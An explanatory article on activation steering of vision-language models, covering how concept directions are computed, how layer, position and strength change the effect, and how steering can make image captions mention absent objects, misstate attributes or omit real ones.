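# Activation steering of vision-language models and the accuracy of their image captions

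## What does it mean to steer a model that captions images?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text, so it can caption a photograph. Activation steering changes what the model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing its trained weights. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, an open VLM from Google, a photograph of a zebra. When they added a vector representing "pizza" to the activations that carry the image, the model described pizzas.

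The steering worked, in that the concept the researchers pushed toward appeared in the text. But the text failed as a description of the photograph, and this was not an isolated failure. In one of their tests, similar additions put absent objects into as many as 87% of captions. Whether steering worked and whether the caption is still true are therefore separate questions.

### From image to caption

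Most current VLMs consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*). The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, the connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the caption.

Gemma 3, for example, resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels and passes it to SigLIP, an encoder of about 400 million parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the remaining steps. SigLIP cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection gives the resulting 256 vectors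 the width that the language model expects. These vectors, called image tokens, are all that the language model receives of the picture. Each corresponds only loosely to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

The image tokens join the tokens of the instruction ("Describe this image") in a single sequence. From there the model works as an ordinary text generator. Khayatan and colleagues write one step of it as

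ŷₚ = f(h₁, …, h_N, …, hₚ)

where f is the language model, h₁ to h_N are the image tokens, the vectors after them stand for the instruction and for whatever the model has written so far, and ŷₚ is the next token. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it produces an end marker. A caption therefore feeds on itself. Once the word "pizza" is on the page, it is part of the input for every later word.

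The language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes this term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A layer is a processing step that reads the vectors, brings in information from other positions (attention), runs a small network on each position separately, and adds the results back to the stream. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. After the last one, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it is a list of 2,560 numbers (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

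A researcher can intervene at three places along this path.

The earliest place to steer is inside the visual encoder, which has its own residual stream. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a uniformly white image, added the vector of a single visual feature at every position of one encoder layer, and prompted the language model to describe the image. For one feature, the answer was "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries." Not every VLM has an encoder to steer. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines Gemma 4 12B, which feeds pixel patches to the language model without one.

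Steering can also change the image tokens after they enter the language model. The pizza vector was added to these tokens at layer 21. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues alter the 256 image positions only during the model's single pass over the prompt, before it writes anything, so every word of the caption draws on the altered tokens.

The last place to steer is the answer positions, where the model writes its caption. In Gemma-3-27B, the same researchers start steering at the four tokens that open the model's reply and push it toward the concept again at each token it generates. This leaves the image tokens unchanged because they come earlier in the sequence.

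### Adding a direction

At any of these places the basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one position in one layer. The vector v is the concept direction. It has as many numbers as h, and researchers often scale it to length 1. The number α is the steering strength. The sum h′ = h + αv replaces h, and the remaining layers use it as their input. A positive α pushes the activation toward the concept, a negative one pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Researchers usually find v by comparing activations with and without the concept. For a visual direction such as pizza, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues averaged the image-token activations for a picture of the concept and subtracted the mean over the pictures of all their concepts.

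A value of α is hard to interpret alone because the length of activations varies greatly between layers and models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore use a relative strength: they multiply v by the length of h as well as by α. At layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, the image-token activations have a length of about 15,600, so a relative strength of 0.2, which they use in their captioning test at image tokens, adds a vector of length about 3,100. If that vector is perpendicular to h, adding it turns the activation by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%. This is a modest geometric change, but the added vector points in the same direction at all 256 positions.

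The formula doesn't account for how much of the target is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out for this kind of addition in text models. At a fixed α, the formula adds the same amount of the pizza vector whether the photograph shows a pizzeria or a zebra.

Steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which would explain why adding a vector moves the text toward a concept rather than just scrambling it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) states the hypothesis as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. If so, adding αv raises the weight of one concept and leaves the others roughly unchanged. Researchers have found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment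 in text models, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The white-image experiment suggests the same for vision. When Ferrando and colleagues tried random vectors of equal length, the descriptions scored substantially worse on every metric, so the vector's direction matters, not just the disturbance it causes.

Still, the linear representation hypothesis is an approximation. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, bases the whole family of steering methods on the hypothesis but grants that many features are only approximately linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same. Colour is a good example of the problem in VLMs. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision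 Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 100 hues around the colour wheel and found that they form a closed, warped loop, with the greens bunched together. Individual colours such as red and blue have usable directions, but no single direction represents hue.

Directions also overlap, because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions and so cannot give each one a direction at right angles to all the rest. If u is the unit direction of some other concept, steering changes the activation's component along u by α(v·u), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. Savietto and colleagues found that the directions for coloured shapes are more alike when the shapes share a colour or a form, so steering toward "red square" also steers partly toward "red circle". I expect this overlap to cause some of the unwanted changes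 in steered captions, but we cannot tell how many from the formula alone, because the later layers are not linear and may damp or amplify a small overlap.

### Where the method came from

Steering by addition began with text models in 2023, when Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition. They ran a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued another prompt. Steered this way, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues also mention earlier related work in image generation from 2016, which shifted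 generated faces along a direction for smiling.

A direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. They also found that larger multipliers degraded the quality of open-ended text, which matters for captions. The August 2024 conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, and other researchers often cite the paper under that name.

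Researchers began applying steering to VLMs around 2024. Savietto and colleagues cite a multimodal application from that year, but there was so little work that Khayatan and colleagues still described the use of such methods on multimodal models as unexplored in January 2025. The literature has grown quickly since. *AmbiSteer* (2026) cites 2025 work on general control of VLMs and on hallucination, as well as a method for steering refusals. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites at least half a dozen methods that intervene on a VLM's internal states to reduce hallucination. Much of the field therefore uses the same kind of tool that made a model report pizzas in a zebra photograph, but to make descriptions more accurate.

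### What counts as a faithful caption

A caption is faithful if all its claims are true of the image. The unsteered caption is only a point of comparison, because an unsteered model makes mistakes too. Faithfulness also differs from coverage. For example, "A zebra" is a faithful caption of a crowded savannah scene, but it leaves out most of the scene.

Suppose a photograph shows two zebras grazing beside a dirt road, and the unsteered model writes "Two zebras graze beside a dirt road." Steering could change that caption in several ways (the examples are invented):

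| Change | Steered caption | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | A dirt road runs past two grazing zebras. | Yes |
| Tone | Lunchtime for two zebras by a dirt road! | Yes |
| False mention | Two zebras graze beside a pizza on a dirt road. | No |
| Wrong attribute | Two green zebras graze beside a dirt road. | No |
| Omission | A photograph of a dirt road. | Yes, but the zebras are gone |

Changes of emphasis and tone are legitimate. Someone who steers a model toward places wants the caption to mention the road first, and the road is in the photograph. Tone needs more care than the table suggests, because words that set a mood can also make factual claims. "Two frightened zebras" makes a claim about the animals that the photograph may not support, whereas "a lonely road" may only set a mood.

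A false mention is a claim that something is in the image when it is not. If that something is an object, the error is usually called object hallucination. A wrong attribute is easier to miss because the object is real. When Savietto and colleagues replaced the direction for red with the direction for blue, a VLM described a red rose as blue, in text that was still fluent and on topic. Checking only for absent objects would not have caught this error.

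An omission occurs when steering removes from the caption something that is in the image and that the unsteered caption named. The remaining sentences can all still be true, so a test of faithfulness alone will not catch it. Removing an object that the unsteered caption wrongly named is a correction. In practice, omissions and falsehoods can be hard to separate. For example, "an empty dirt road" leaves out the zebras and also falsely describes the road as empty.

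Drift is the movement of a caption away from the image and toward the steered concept, and it consists of false mentions, wrong attributes and omissions. Some experiments produce drift on purpose. In one test with several coloured shapes in the image, Savietto and colleagues counted a steering attempt as successful only if the model's description included shape B, which was not in the image, left out shape A, which was, and still described a third shape C correctly. Every success therefore involves both a false mention and an omission, so a high score is evidence of precise control even though the descriptions are untrue.

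## Where does a concept direction come from?

Researchers usually build the vector v from a comparison, and what they put on each side of it decides what the vector means.

### Comparing averages

The simplest method is the difference in means. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write it as

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

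where xᵢ⁺ is an image with the concept, xᵢ⁻ is its partner without the concept, and h is the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researchers run the model on both images of a pair, subtract one activation from the other, and average the differences over N pairs. They used 100 pairs and read the activation at the last input token. If the pairs are independent, averaging 100 of them cuts the random error to about a tenth of what a single pair would give.

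In an invented example, each activation has three numbers. The first rises with pizza, the second with grass and the third with tables. Images with pizza average (3, 1, 2) and images without it average (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, 0), a pizza direction with no grass or table component.

Adding directions of this kind changes what models write, but it works better for some concepts than others. Deng and colleagues added them to six VLMs with α = 1. At the best layer, the models named the target concept in an average of 59% of cases for physical objects, 75% for emotions, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. These figures don't measure whether the text described the image accurately.

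A second method starts from a set of classes rather than pairs. It takes the mean activation for one class, called the centroid, and subtracts the mean over all classes:

v = μ_c − μ_global

Savietto and colleagues built such directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape. Each combination had 81 synthetic images, each showing a single shape at a different position on a white background. The background contributes equally to every class, so the subtraction removes its contribution.

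The two formulas are closer than they look. With K classes of equal size, the global mean is μ_c/K plus (K − 1)/K times the mean of all the other classes, μ_rest. Substituting this gives

μ_c − μ_global = ((K − 1)/K) (μ_c − μ_rest)

Subtracting the mean of the whole collection from the concept's mean gives the difference in means between the concept and everything else, multiplied by 35/36 when there are 36 classes. Scaling the vector to length 1 removes this factor, so the comparison set matters more than the choice between the formulas. A "red square" centroid contrasts red squares with other coloured shapes. If the researchers had subtracted the mean for blank images instead, the direction would also have contained whatever the model represents for "there is a shape here".

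The pizza vector in the zebra experiment was a centroid of this kind, though Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used only one generated image for each of their 150 concepts.

### What else the direction carries

Now suppose that the pizza photographs come from restaurants, so they also show tables, and average (3, 1, 4). The images without pizza still average (1, 1, 2). The difference is now (2, 0, 2), so the direction represents "table" as strongly as "pizza". Adding it to a zebra photograph with the activation (0, 5, 0) gives (2, 5, 2). A caption might then falsely mention both a pizza and a table, although the researcher wanted to add only the pizza.

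More generally, let p be the share of concept images that contain a table and q the share of comparison images that do. If a table raises the third number by k, tables add (p − q)k to the direction's third number. In the example, p − q is 1 and k is 2. If tables are equally common in both sets, they add nothing. Collecting more restaurant photographs doesn't remove the table component, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't change p − q.

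Contamination also weakens the intended effect at a given strength. Scaled to length 1, the contaminated direction is about (0.71, 0, 0.71), so it pushes 29% less toward pizza than the clean direction (1, 0, 0). Raising α to compensate also increases the push toward tables.

This is one reason why steering can bring in things nobody asked for. A table in a steered caption doesn't prove contamination, though. Because the caption feeds on itself, the model may write "on a wooden table" simply because it has just written "pizza". To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compute a table direction u of length 1 from other images and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

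v′ = v − (v·u)u

With u = (0, 0, 1), this subtraction turns (2, 0, 2) back into (2, 0, 0). If the tables then disappear from the captions, contamination was probably the cause. In a real model, the pizza and table directions may overlap even when both are clean. If they do, the subtraction would also remove part of the pizza direction.

Choosing the images well is a better remedy. For physical objects, Deng and colleagues drew their pairs from ImgEdit and MagicBrush, two collections of pictures edited to follow instructions. If the instruction adds a pizza to a table, the table is in both pictures and cancels out. Traces of the editing would remain in the direction if they appeared in only one picture of each pair. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of a single centred object on a plain background. The background cancels out because all 150 images share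 it, but a plate under the pizza would not cancel out.

Contamination is easy to miss because the usual scores cover only the intended concept. Deng and colleagues measured how often the target appears, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted captions that mention the injected object. On either measure, a caption would score the same with or without an unrequested table. The arithmetic shows how contamination can arise, but how much of it ends up in real captions is an open question.

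### Training a classifier

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from activations whether a concept is present. In its simplest form, it computes a score w·h + b from the activation vector h and converts it into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make these predictions more accurate, and w, scaled to length 1, serves as the concept direction.

An image gives the probe many vectors to read, so Savietto and colleagues let it learn which ones to attend to. Their probe has one main vector, u, and works in two steps:

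aₜ = exp(hₜ·u + b₁) / Σₛ exp(hₛ·u + b₁)

ŷ = σ(w Σₜ aₜ(hₜ·u) + b₂)

The first line gives image token t a weight aₜ that increases with the score hₜ·u, which measures how far hₜ points along u. The second line, where w is a single number, averages those scores using the weights and applies the function σ to get a probability ŷ that the concept is present. The concept direction is u divided by its length.

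A direction that classifies well can still be a poor one to add. Suppose, in another invented example, that a photograph's brightness adds an amount s to both numbers of a two-number activation, and pizza adds 2 to the first number only. Photographs without pizza give (s, s) and photographs with pizza give (2 + s, s). If average brightness is similar in both groups, the difference in means is about (2, 0), which is the change pizza makes to the activation. But the first number alone can't reliably identify pizza, because a bright photograph without pizza can have the same first number as a dark one with it. The first number minus the second is always 2 with pizza and 0 without, so a probe will tend toward the direction (1, −1). This direction classifies perfectly, but adding it to an activation also lowers the second number, which pizza doesn't change.

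### Which directions changed what the model reported?

Savietto and colleagues ran the same test on probes and centroids in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed directions for six colours from synthetic shapes and applied them to 60 real photographs, ten per colour. For each photograph, they replaced the direction of the true colour with each of the other five in turn, for a total of 300 attempts, and asked the model to name the object's colour in one word. An attempt succeeded if the model named the new colour. They kept only photographs whose colour the model had named correctly before steering.

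They also tested the 36 colour-shape combinations on synthetic images with several shapes, using yes/no questions. Under the strict definition given earlier, a test succeeded only if the model reported the new shape, stopped reporting the old one, and did not change its answer about a third.

| Direction | Colour: Qwen | Colour: InternVL | Colour: Gemma | Combination: Qwen | Combination: InternVL | Combination: Gemma |
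|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, regularised | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

Classification accuracy seems to be a bad way to choose a steering vector. The plain probes detected colours in new synthetic images with at least 99.6% accuracy and combinations with at least 98%, but their directions mostly failed at steering. A second kind of probe averages all the image tokens. In Qwen it detected combinations with only 88% accuracy, but its directions steered successfully in 53.5% of attempts, compared with none for the plain probe, which was 99.9% accurate.

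The regularised probes show that the probe vectors contained some of the useful information. If colour and shape vary independently, six colours and six shapes need only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions. Savietto and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis to the 36 probe vectors. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and they kept only the ten leading components. Steering improved in all three models, and in InternVL the resulting directions did better than the centroids.

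Centroids were the safer choice overall, but not for every concept. When the researchers tried to change the shape of objects in real photographs, centroids succeeded in 19.7% of attempts in Qwen, 25.8% in Gemma and 1.1% in InternVL, where regularised probes reached 22%. A direction learned from clean synthetic shapes may have little to do with how a model represents the shape of a real object, such as a round swimming pool.

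The differences in the table can't be attributed to the formulas alone. The probes learned from crowded scenes and the centroids came from images of single shapes, so the data differed along with the method. The exchange also moves each activation only as far as it already extends along the old direction. If activations extend only a little way along a probe's direction, the exchange barely changes them, and a fixed addition might have worked better. The scored answers were single words, so the results don't establish that centroids would do equally well in full captions.

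### Learning features first and naming them later

Averages and probes require a researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, and the researcher works out afterwards what each feature stands for. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write the encoder and decoder as

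a = σ(W_encᵀ(h − b))

ĥ = W_decᵀa + b

The encoder turns the activation h into a long list a. The function σ keeps only the strongest entries, so most of a is zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ, a weighted sum of the rows of W_dec plus a constant b. Training makes ĥ resemble h while limiting how many features are active. Row k of W_dec, written dₖ, is the direction of feature k.

Pach and colleagues steer by setting one feature, k, to a chosen value c at every image token and leaving the others unchanged. By the decoder formula, this changes the rebuilt activation by (c − aₖ)dₖ, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was, whereas adding αv changes every activation by the same amount.

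Researchers attached a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the visual encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. The SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Images that strongly activated one of these features showed pencils. The researchers gave the model a white image and asked for a love poem, and it wrote more and more about pencils as they raised this feature. They then set 1,000 features, one at a time, to 100 and asked for a one-word description of the white image. Similarity between the answer and the images typical of the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairings of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairings scored 0.283, so the gain is about half the difference between random and correct pairings.

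Unlike averages, an SAE loses some information, because the model receives the rebuilt activation ĥ in place of h. In tests on the last layer of CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses, SAEs reproduced between 31% and 75% of the variance, depending on how many features could be active. The rest is missing from the image tokens even if nobody changes a feature, so a fair baseline caption should also be generated from ĥ, with no features changed.

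An SAE doesn't rule out contamination either. If pizzas and tables always appear together in the training images, training favours one feature for both over two, because it penalises extra active features. The researcher would then look at the feature's most typical images, see pizzas, and name it "pizza", although it also represents tables.

### Directions made from words

A text direction needs no images at all. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the model the message "Tell me about pizza." and recorded the activation at the last token. They then did the same for 50 baseline words, such as "river", "money" and "violin", and subtracted the mean:

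v = h("Tell me about pizza.") − (1/50) Σ_w h("Tell me about w.")

The subtraction removes the contribution of the fixed wording. Because the direction is computed from text, it cannot include a table that happens to appear in a photograph of pizza, though it may include other things the model associates with pizza as a topic of conversation.

This method is convenient, and according to Savietto and colleagues most steering of multimodal models has relied on text-derived vectors. But Gemma-3-27B doesn't have a single direction for a concept such as "pizza" that applies to both text and images, so a text-derived vector may not work equally well everywhere. For each of 150 concepts, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the text direction most similar to the visual direction. The two belonged to the same concept in only 4% of cases at layer 13, though chance would give 0.7%, and in 33% at layer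 37 and 67% at layer 53.

This mismatch affects steering. When the researchers added text directions at the image tokens, the model never reported the concept at any layer or strength. Strong additions disturbed the model about as much as random vectors did. When asked whether someone had injected a thought, it said yes in 50% of trials with text directions and 49% with random vectors. When the researchers added visual directions at the same tokens, the model reported the absent object as visible in 47% of trials at layer 21.

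The advantage can shift to text directions at the positions where the model writes its answer. At layer 37, the model correctly named the concept as an injected thought, without claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials with text directions and 4.7% with visual directions. At layer 29, the rates were similar, at 5.3% for text and 6.7% for visual.

Text directions match visual directions more closely in later layers, but too late for text directions to work at the image tokens. Visual directions work there between layers 5 and 21, where the match is still poor. The match is good by layer 53, but the rest of the model stops taking information from the image tokens well before then.

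Part of the measured gap may come from how the directions were made. The text direction comes from a single token at the end of a prompt, while the visual direction comes from an average over 256 image tokens for one generated picture. The directions therefore differ in position and amount of averaging as well as modality.

Evidence from a different kind of model suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, which convert images and captions into vectors in one shared space. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then paired features that tended to be active on matching images and captions. Many paired features pointed in different directions, even among pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, which would not happen if the shared space used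 one direction per concept. The image and text features for baseball, for example, were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42).

Some of that angle could be noise, since separately trained SAEs need not learn identical directions. But Lee and colleagues also show mathematically why a single direction represents both imperfectly. If an image direction and a text direction have cosine similarity ρ, the best single direction lies halfway between them and loses (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length, which is 21% for baseball. An SAE with enough capacity will instead learn separate image and text features for the same concept.

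Lee and colleagues keep both the image and text dictionaries and record which features correspond. To steer an image vector toward a concept, they find the text feature that is activated most strongly by captions naming the concept, look up the matching image feature, and add that feature's direction to the vector. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, this method retrieved images of the target concept better than the SAEs trained to encourage shared features. A similar lookup could supply visual directions for captioning models without a labelled set of images for each concept, but Lee and colleagues tested only image retrieval and leave models such as LLaVA to future work.

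## How do layer, position and strength change the effect?

Steering with the same pizza direction can leave a caption unchanged, make it mention a pizza or reduce it to repeated words, depending on the strength, the layer and the token positions where the direction is added. These settings interact, so a strength that works in one layer can be ineffective or ruin the caption in another.

### Absolute and relative strength

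An absolute strength adds αv as it stands, whereas the relative strength introduced earlier scales the push to the length of the activation:

h′ = h + α|h|v

Here |h| is the length of h, and v has length 1. If v is perpendicular to h, steering rotates the activation by arctan(α), so doubling α from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the rotation from about 11 to 22 degrees. The activation also becomes about 8% longer instead of 2%.

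Absolute strengths are hard to compare across layers because raw concept vectors, before they are scaled to length 1, grow faster with depth than activations do. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured the lengths of both in Gemma-3-27B, using text directions and the activations at the start of the model's reply. The last two columns below come from dividing their measurements.

| Layer | Length of activation | Length of raw concept vector | Vector as share of activation | Multiple of the vector needed for a relative strength of 0.2 |
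|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 1.8% | 11.3 |
| 29 | 47,856 | 1,242 | 2.6% | 7.7 |
| 33 | 45,314 | 2,394 | 5.3% | 3.8 |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 11.3% | 1.8 |

Between layers 21 and 41, the concept vectors grow about twentyfold, but the activations grow only about threefold. Adding the raw vector once therefore shifts the activations by about 2% of their size at layer 21 and 11% at layer 41. A researcher who used this same setting at every layer might conclude that a concept belongs to the late layers, when the shift was simply larger there.

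Relative strength also has a drawback, because the same value can be a much more unusual change for the model at one layer than at another. When v is an unscaled difference in means, α = 1 adds the average change that the concept itself makes to the activation. A relative strength of 0.2 adds about eleven times that change at layer 21 but less than twice that change at layer 41.

Relative strengths don't transfer between models either. The best relative strength for getting a model to identify an added concept was 0.2 in Gemma-3-27B, 1.3 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 0.8 in four other VLMs. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference between Gemma and Qwen to very large values in a few dimensions of Gemma's activations. As an invented example, suppose an activation has a length of 15,600 and these few dimensions account for 15,000. The other dimensions then have a combined length of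 only about 4,300. A push of 3,100 has a relative strength of about 0.2, but it is more than 70% of the length of the other dimensions. The angle of 11 degrees can therefore make the push look gentler than it is.

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength by trying many combinations, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), a paper on text models. Its method steers at every layer, partly because later layers can compensate for a change made in an earlier one. A small trained gate sets the strength based on the current activation.

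### Why more strength can mean less effect

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified text model in which the activation goes straight to the output. The model multiplies the activation by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding αv raises the logit of token z by αm_z, where m_z is that token's entry in Wv. If p_z is the token's original probability, its steered probability is

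p_z(α) = p_z exp(αm_z) / Σ_y p_y exp(αm_y)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d ln p_z(α) / dα = m_z − m̄(α)

where m̄(α) is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own m is above this average. But the average rises with α, because probability keeps moving to the tokens with the largest m. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and then fall, and only those with the very largest m keep rising.

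As an invented example, suppose the next word can only be "zebra", "food" or "pizza", with m equal to 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| α | zebra | food | pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

As the steering strength α increases, "food" becomes more likely at first and then loses probability to "pizza". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens belonging to it, and they confirmed their predictions on eleven language models. There is therefore a useful range of strengths in which the concept is likely but the probabilities aren't yet concentrated on a few tokens. This range depends on the context, which suggests that no single α suits every image.

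The simplified model can't predict the right α for a VLM, because it has no layers after the push and each of its contexts contains only one concept. But VLMs do show the same kind of collapse. When Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA's captions toward colours, places or sentiments, higher strengths produced more words of the chosen type. Above α = 1, however, the captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human-written captions, fell sharply. A change in style is expected to lower the score somewhat, but the researchers also found that the model sometimes just repeated one or two words.

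### Which kinds of concept work, and in which layers?

Deng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of concepts and layers. They tested two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen models and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each direction was an unscaled average difference over 100 image pairs, which they added with α = 1 at every layer in turn. The success rates below are for each model's best layer.

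| Kind of concept | What the image pairs contrast | Request to the model | Average success rate | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object (entity) | A picture before and after an edit removes the object | Describe the image concisely | 0.587 | 0.395–0.647 |
| Visual style | A picture and a restyled version of it | Describe its style | 0.257 | 0.118–0.562 |
| Emotion | Images of the emotion and images of contentment | Describe its emotional atmosphere | 0.754 | 0.556–0.900 |
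| Abstract concept | Images of the concept and of its opposite | Describe its deep meaning | 0.253 | 0.160–0.360 |

A success means that GPT-4o found the concept, or closely related words, in the steered text when comparing it with the unsteered text. GPT-4o's instructions did not include the image, so it could not check whether either text was true.

Deng and colleagues conclude that VLMs represent emotions in a clearly separable form and abstract concepts in a diffuse one. The test doesn't isolate that difference, because the image pairs and the requests changed along with the kind of concept. An answer to a question about emotional atmosphere would naturally include an emotion word, while an answer to "Describe the image concisely" has no particular reason to mention a fish. The wording can't explain all of the difference in results, though, because success was much lower for style and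 deep meaning, where the requests were just as direct.

The choice of layer mattered most for objects. The researchers measured how evenly success was spread across layers, using one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A value near 0 means that a few layers account for nearly all the success, and a value of 1 means that every layer does equally well. The average was 0.071 for objects, 0.338 for styles, 0.341 for emotions and 0.429 for abstract concepts. A researcher who tries only one layer could therefore easily miss the effect for an object.

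The researchers also recorded, for each sample in the Gemma 3 models, the layer at which steering brought the text closest in meaning to the concept:

- For objects, the best layers formed two groups, one in the middle of the model and one at the end.
- For styles, they were spread over the whole depth.
- For emotions, they were concentrated in the middle.
- For abstract concepts, most were near the end.

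The two Gemma models had similar patterns, but other model families differed, so these positions aren't a general rule.

The two peaks for objects, at layers 19 and 33, are hard to explain. Some objects steered well in the middle layers and poorly later, while others kept improving with depth. Deng and colleagues checked whether the two groups contained different sorts of object, but neither the meanings of the words nor the concept vectors separated them. Based on the curves, they suggest that the model discards some objects once it has recognised them and keeps refining others, but they did not test this directly.

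The layer where steering works best isn't necessarily where the model stores a concept. If the image-derived vectors grow with depth, as the text vectors in Gemma-3-27B do, then α = 1 steers more strongly in later layers. This could explain part of the late peak for abstract concepts, but not the peak for emotions, which came in the middle layers.

### Strong pushes and very large logits

In a separate test, Deng and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 5. Success rose up to about α = 1. At α = 5, it remained high when they steered in intermediate layers but collapsed when they steered in the last ones. Yet the text was most similar to the concept at α = 5, as measured with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into vectors and compares them.

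The two measures can disagree. A text that only repeats "pizza" would probably score high on similarity to pizza, but the judge had instructions to fail nonsense. Similarity to the concept is therefore a poor guide to a safe strength, because it can keep rising after the caption has become nonsense.

The researchers blame the collapse on extremely large logits, which they think trap the model in repetition. They report these as a "logit boost", defined as

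exp(steered logit) / exp(unsteered logit)

for the target word. At α = 5, the boost exceeded 10²⁵, which sounds less dramatic as a logit increase of about 58. It is also not a change in probability. If steering raised every token's logit by 58, each would have a boost of about 10²⁵ while all the probabilities stayed the same. What matters is how much the target's logit rises compared with those of other tokens, and the boost leaves this out.

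In the main results, the boost is a poor predictor of whether the text expresses the target concept. Steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded more often for emotions (79%) than for objects (64%), although the highest boost at any layer was only 560 for emotions and 50 billion for objects. For abstract concepts in Gemma3-4B, even the highest boost was below 1, meaning that steering lowered the target word's logit, but the judge still found the concept in 30% of the texts.

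Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a simpler account of the collapse. As the push gets stronger, the tokens that a direction promotes most end up with all the probability, and these need not form a sentence or even include the concept's name. Later layers may soften the push, but few remain when it is applied near the end of the model. The push may also be larger relative to the activation there. In Gemma-3-27B, five times the raw text vector is 9% of the activation at layer 21 and 57% at layer 41. Measuring the probabilities of all the most probable tokens, at equal relative strength in each layer, would help to distinguish these explanations.

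### Natural scenes, noise and white images

The image also affects how well a direction works. Deng and colleagues added object directions while the model processed natural scenes without the object, plain white images or random noise. The success rate was highest for natural scenes, followed by noise and then white images, even though white images gave the largest logit boost.

The researchers explain this with an "intrinsic visual verification mechanism", in which the language model suppresses an added object when it detects no visual evidence for it. The addition would then succeed more often with noise images than with white ones because the model can mistake random texture for the object. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't locate such a mechanism or switch it off.

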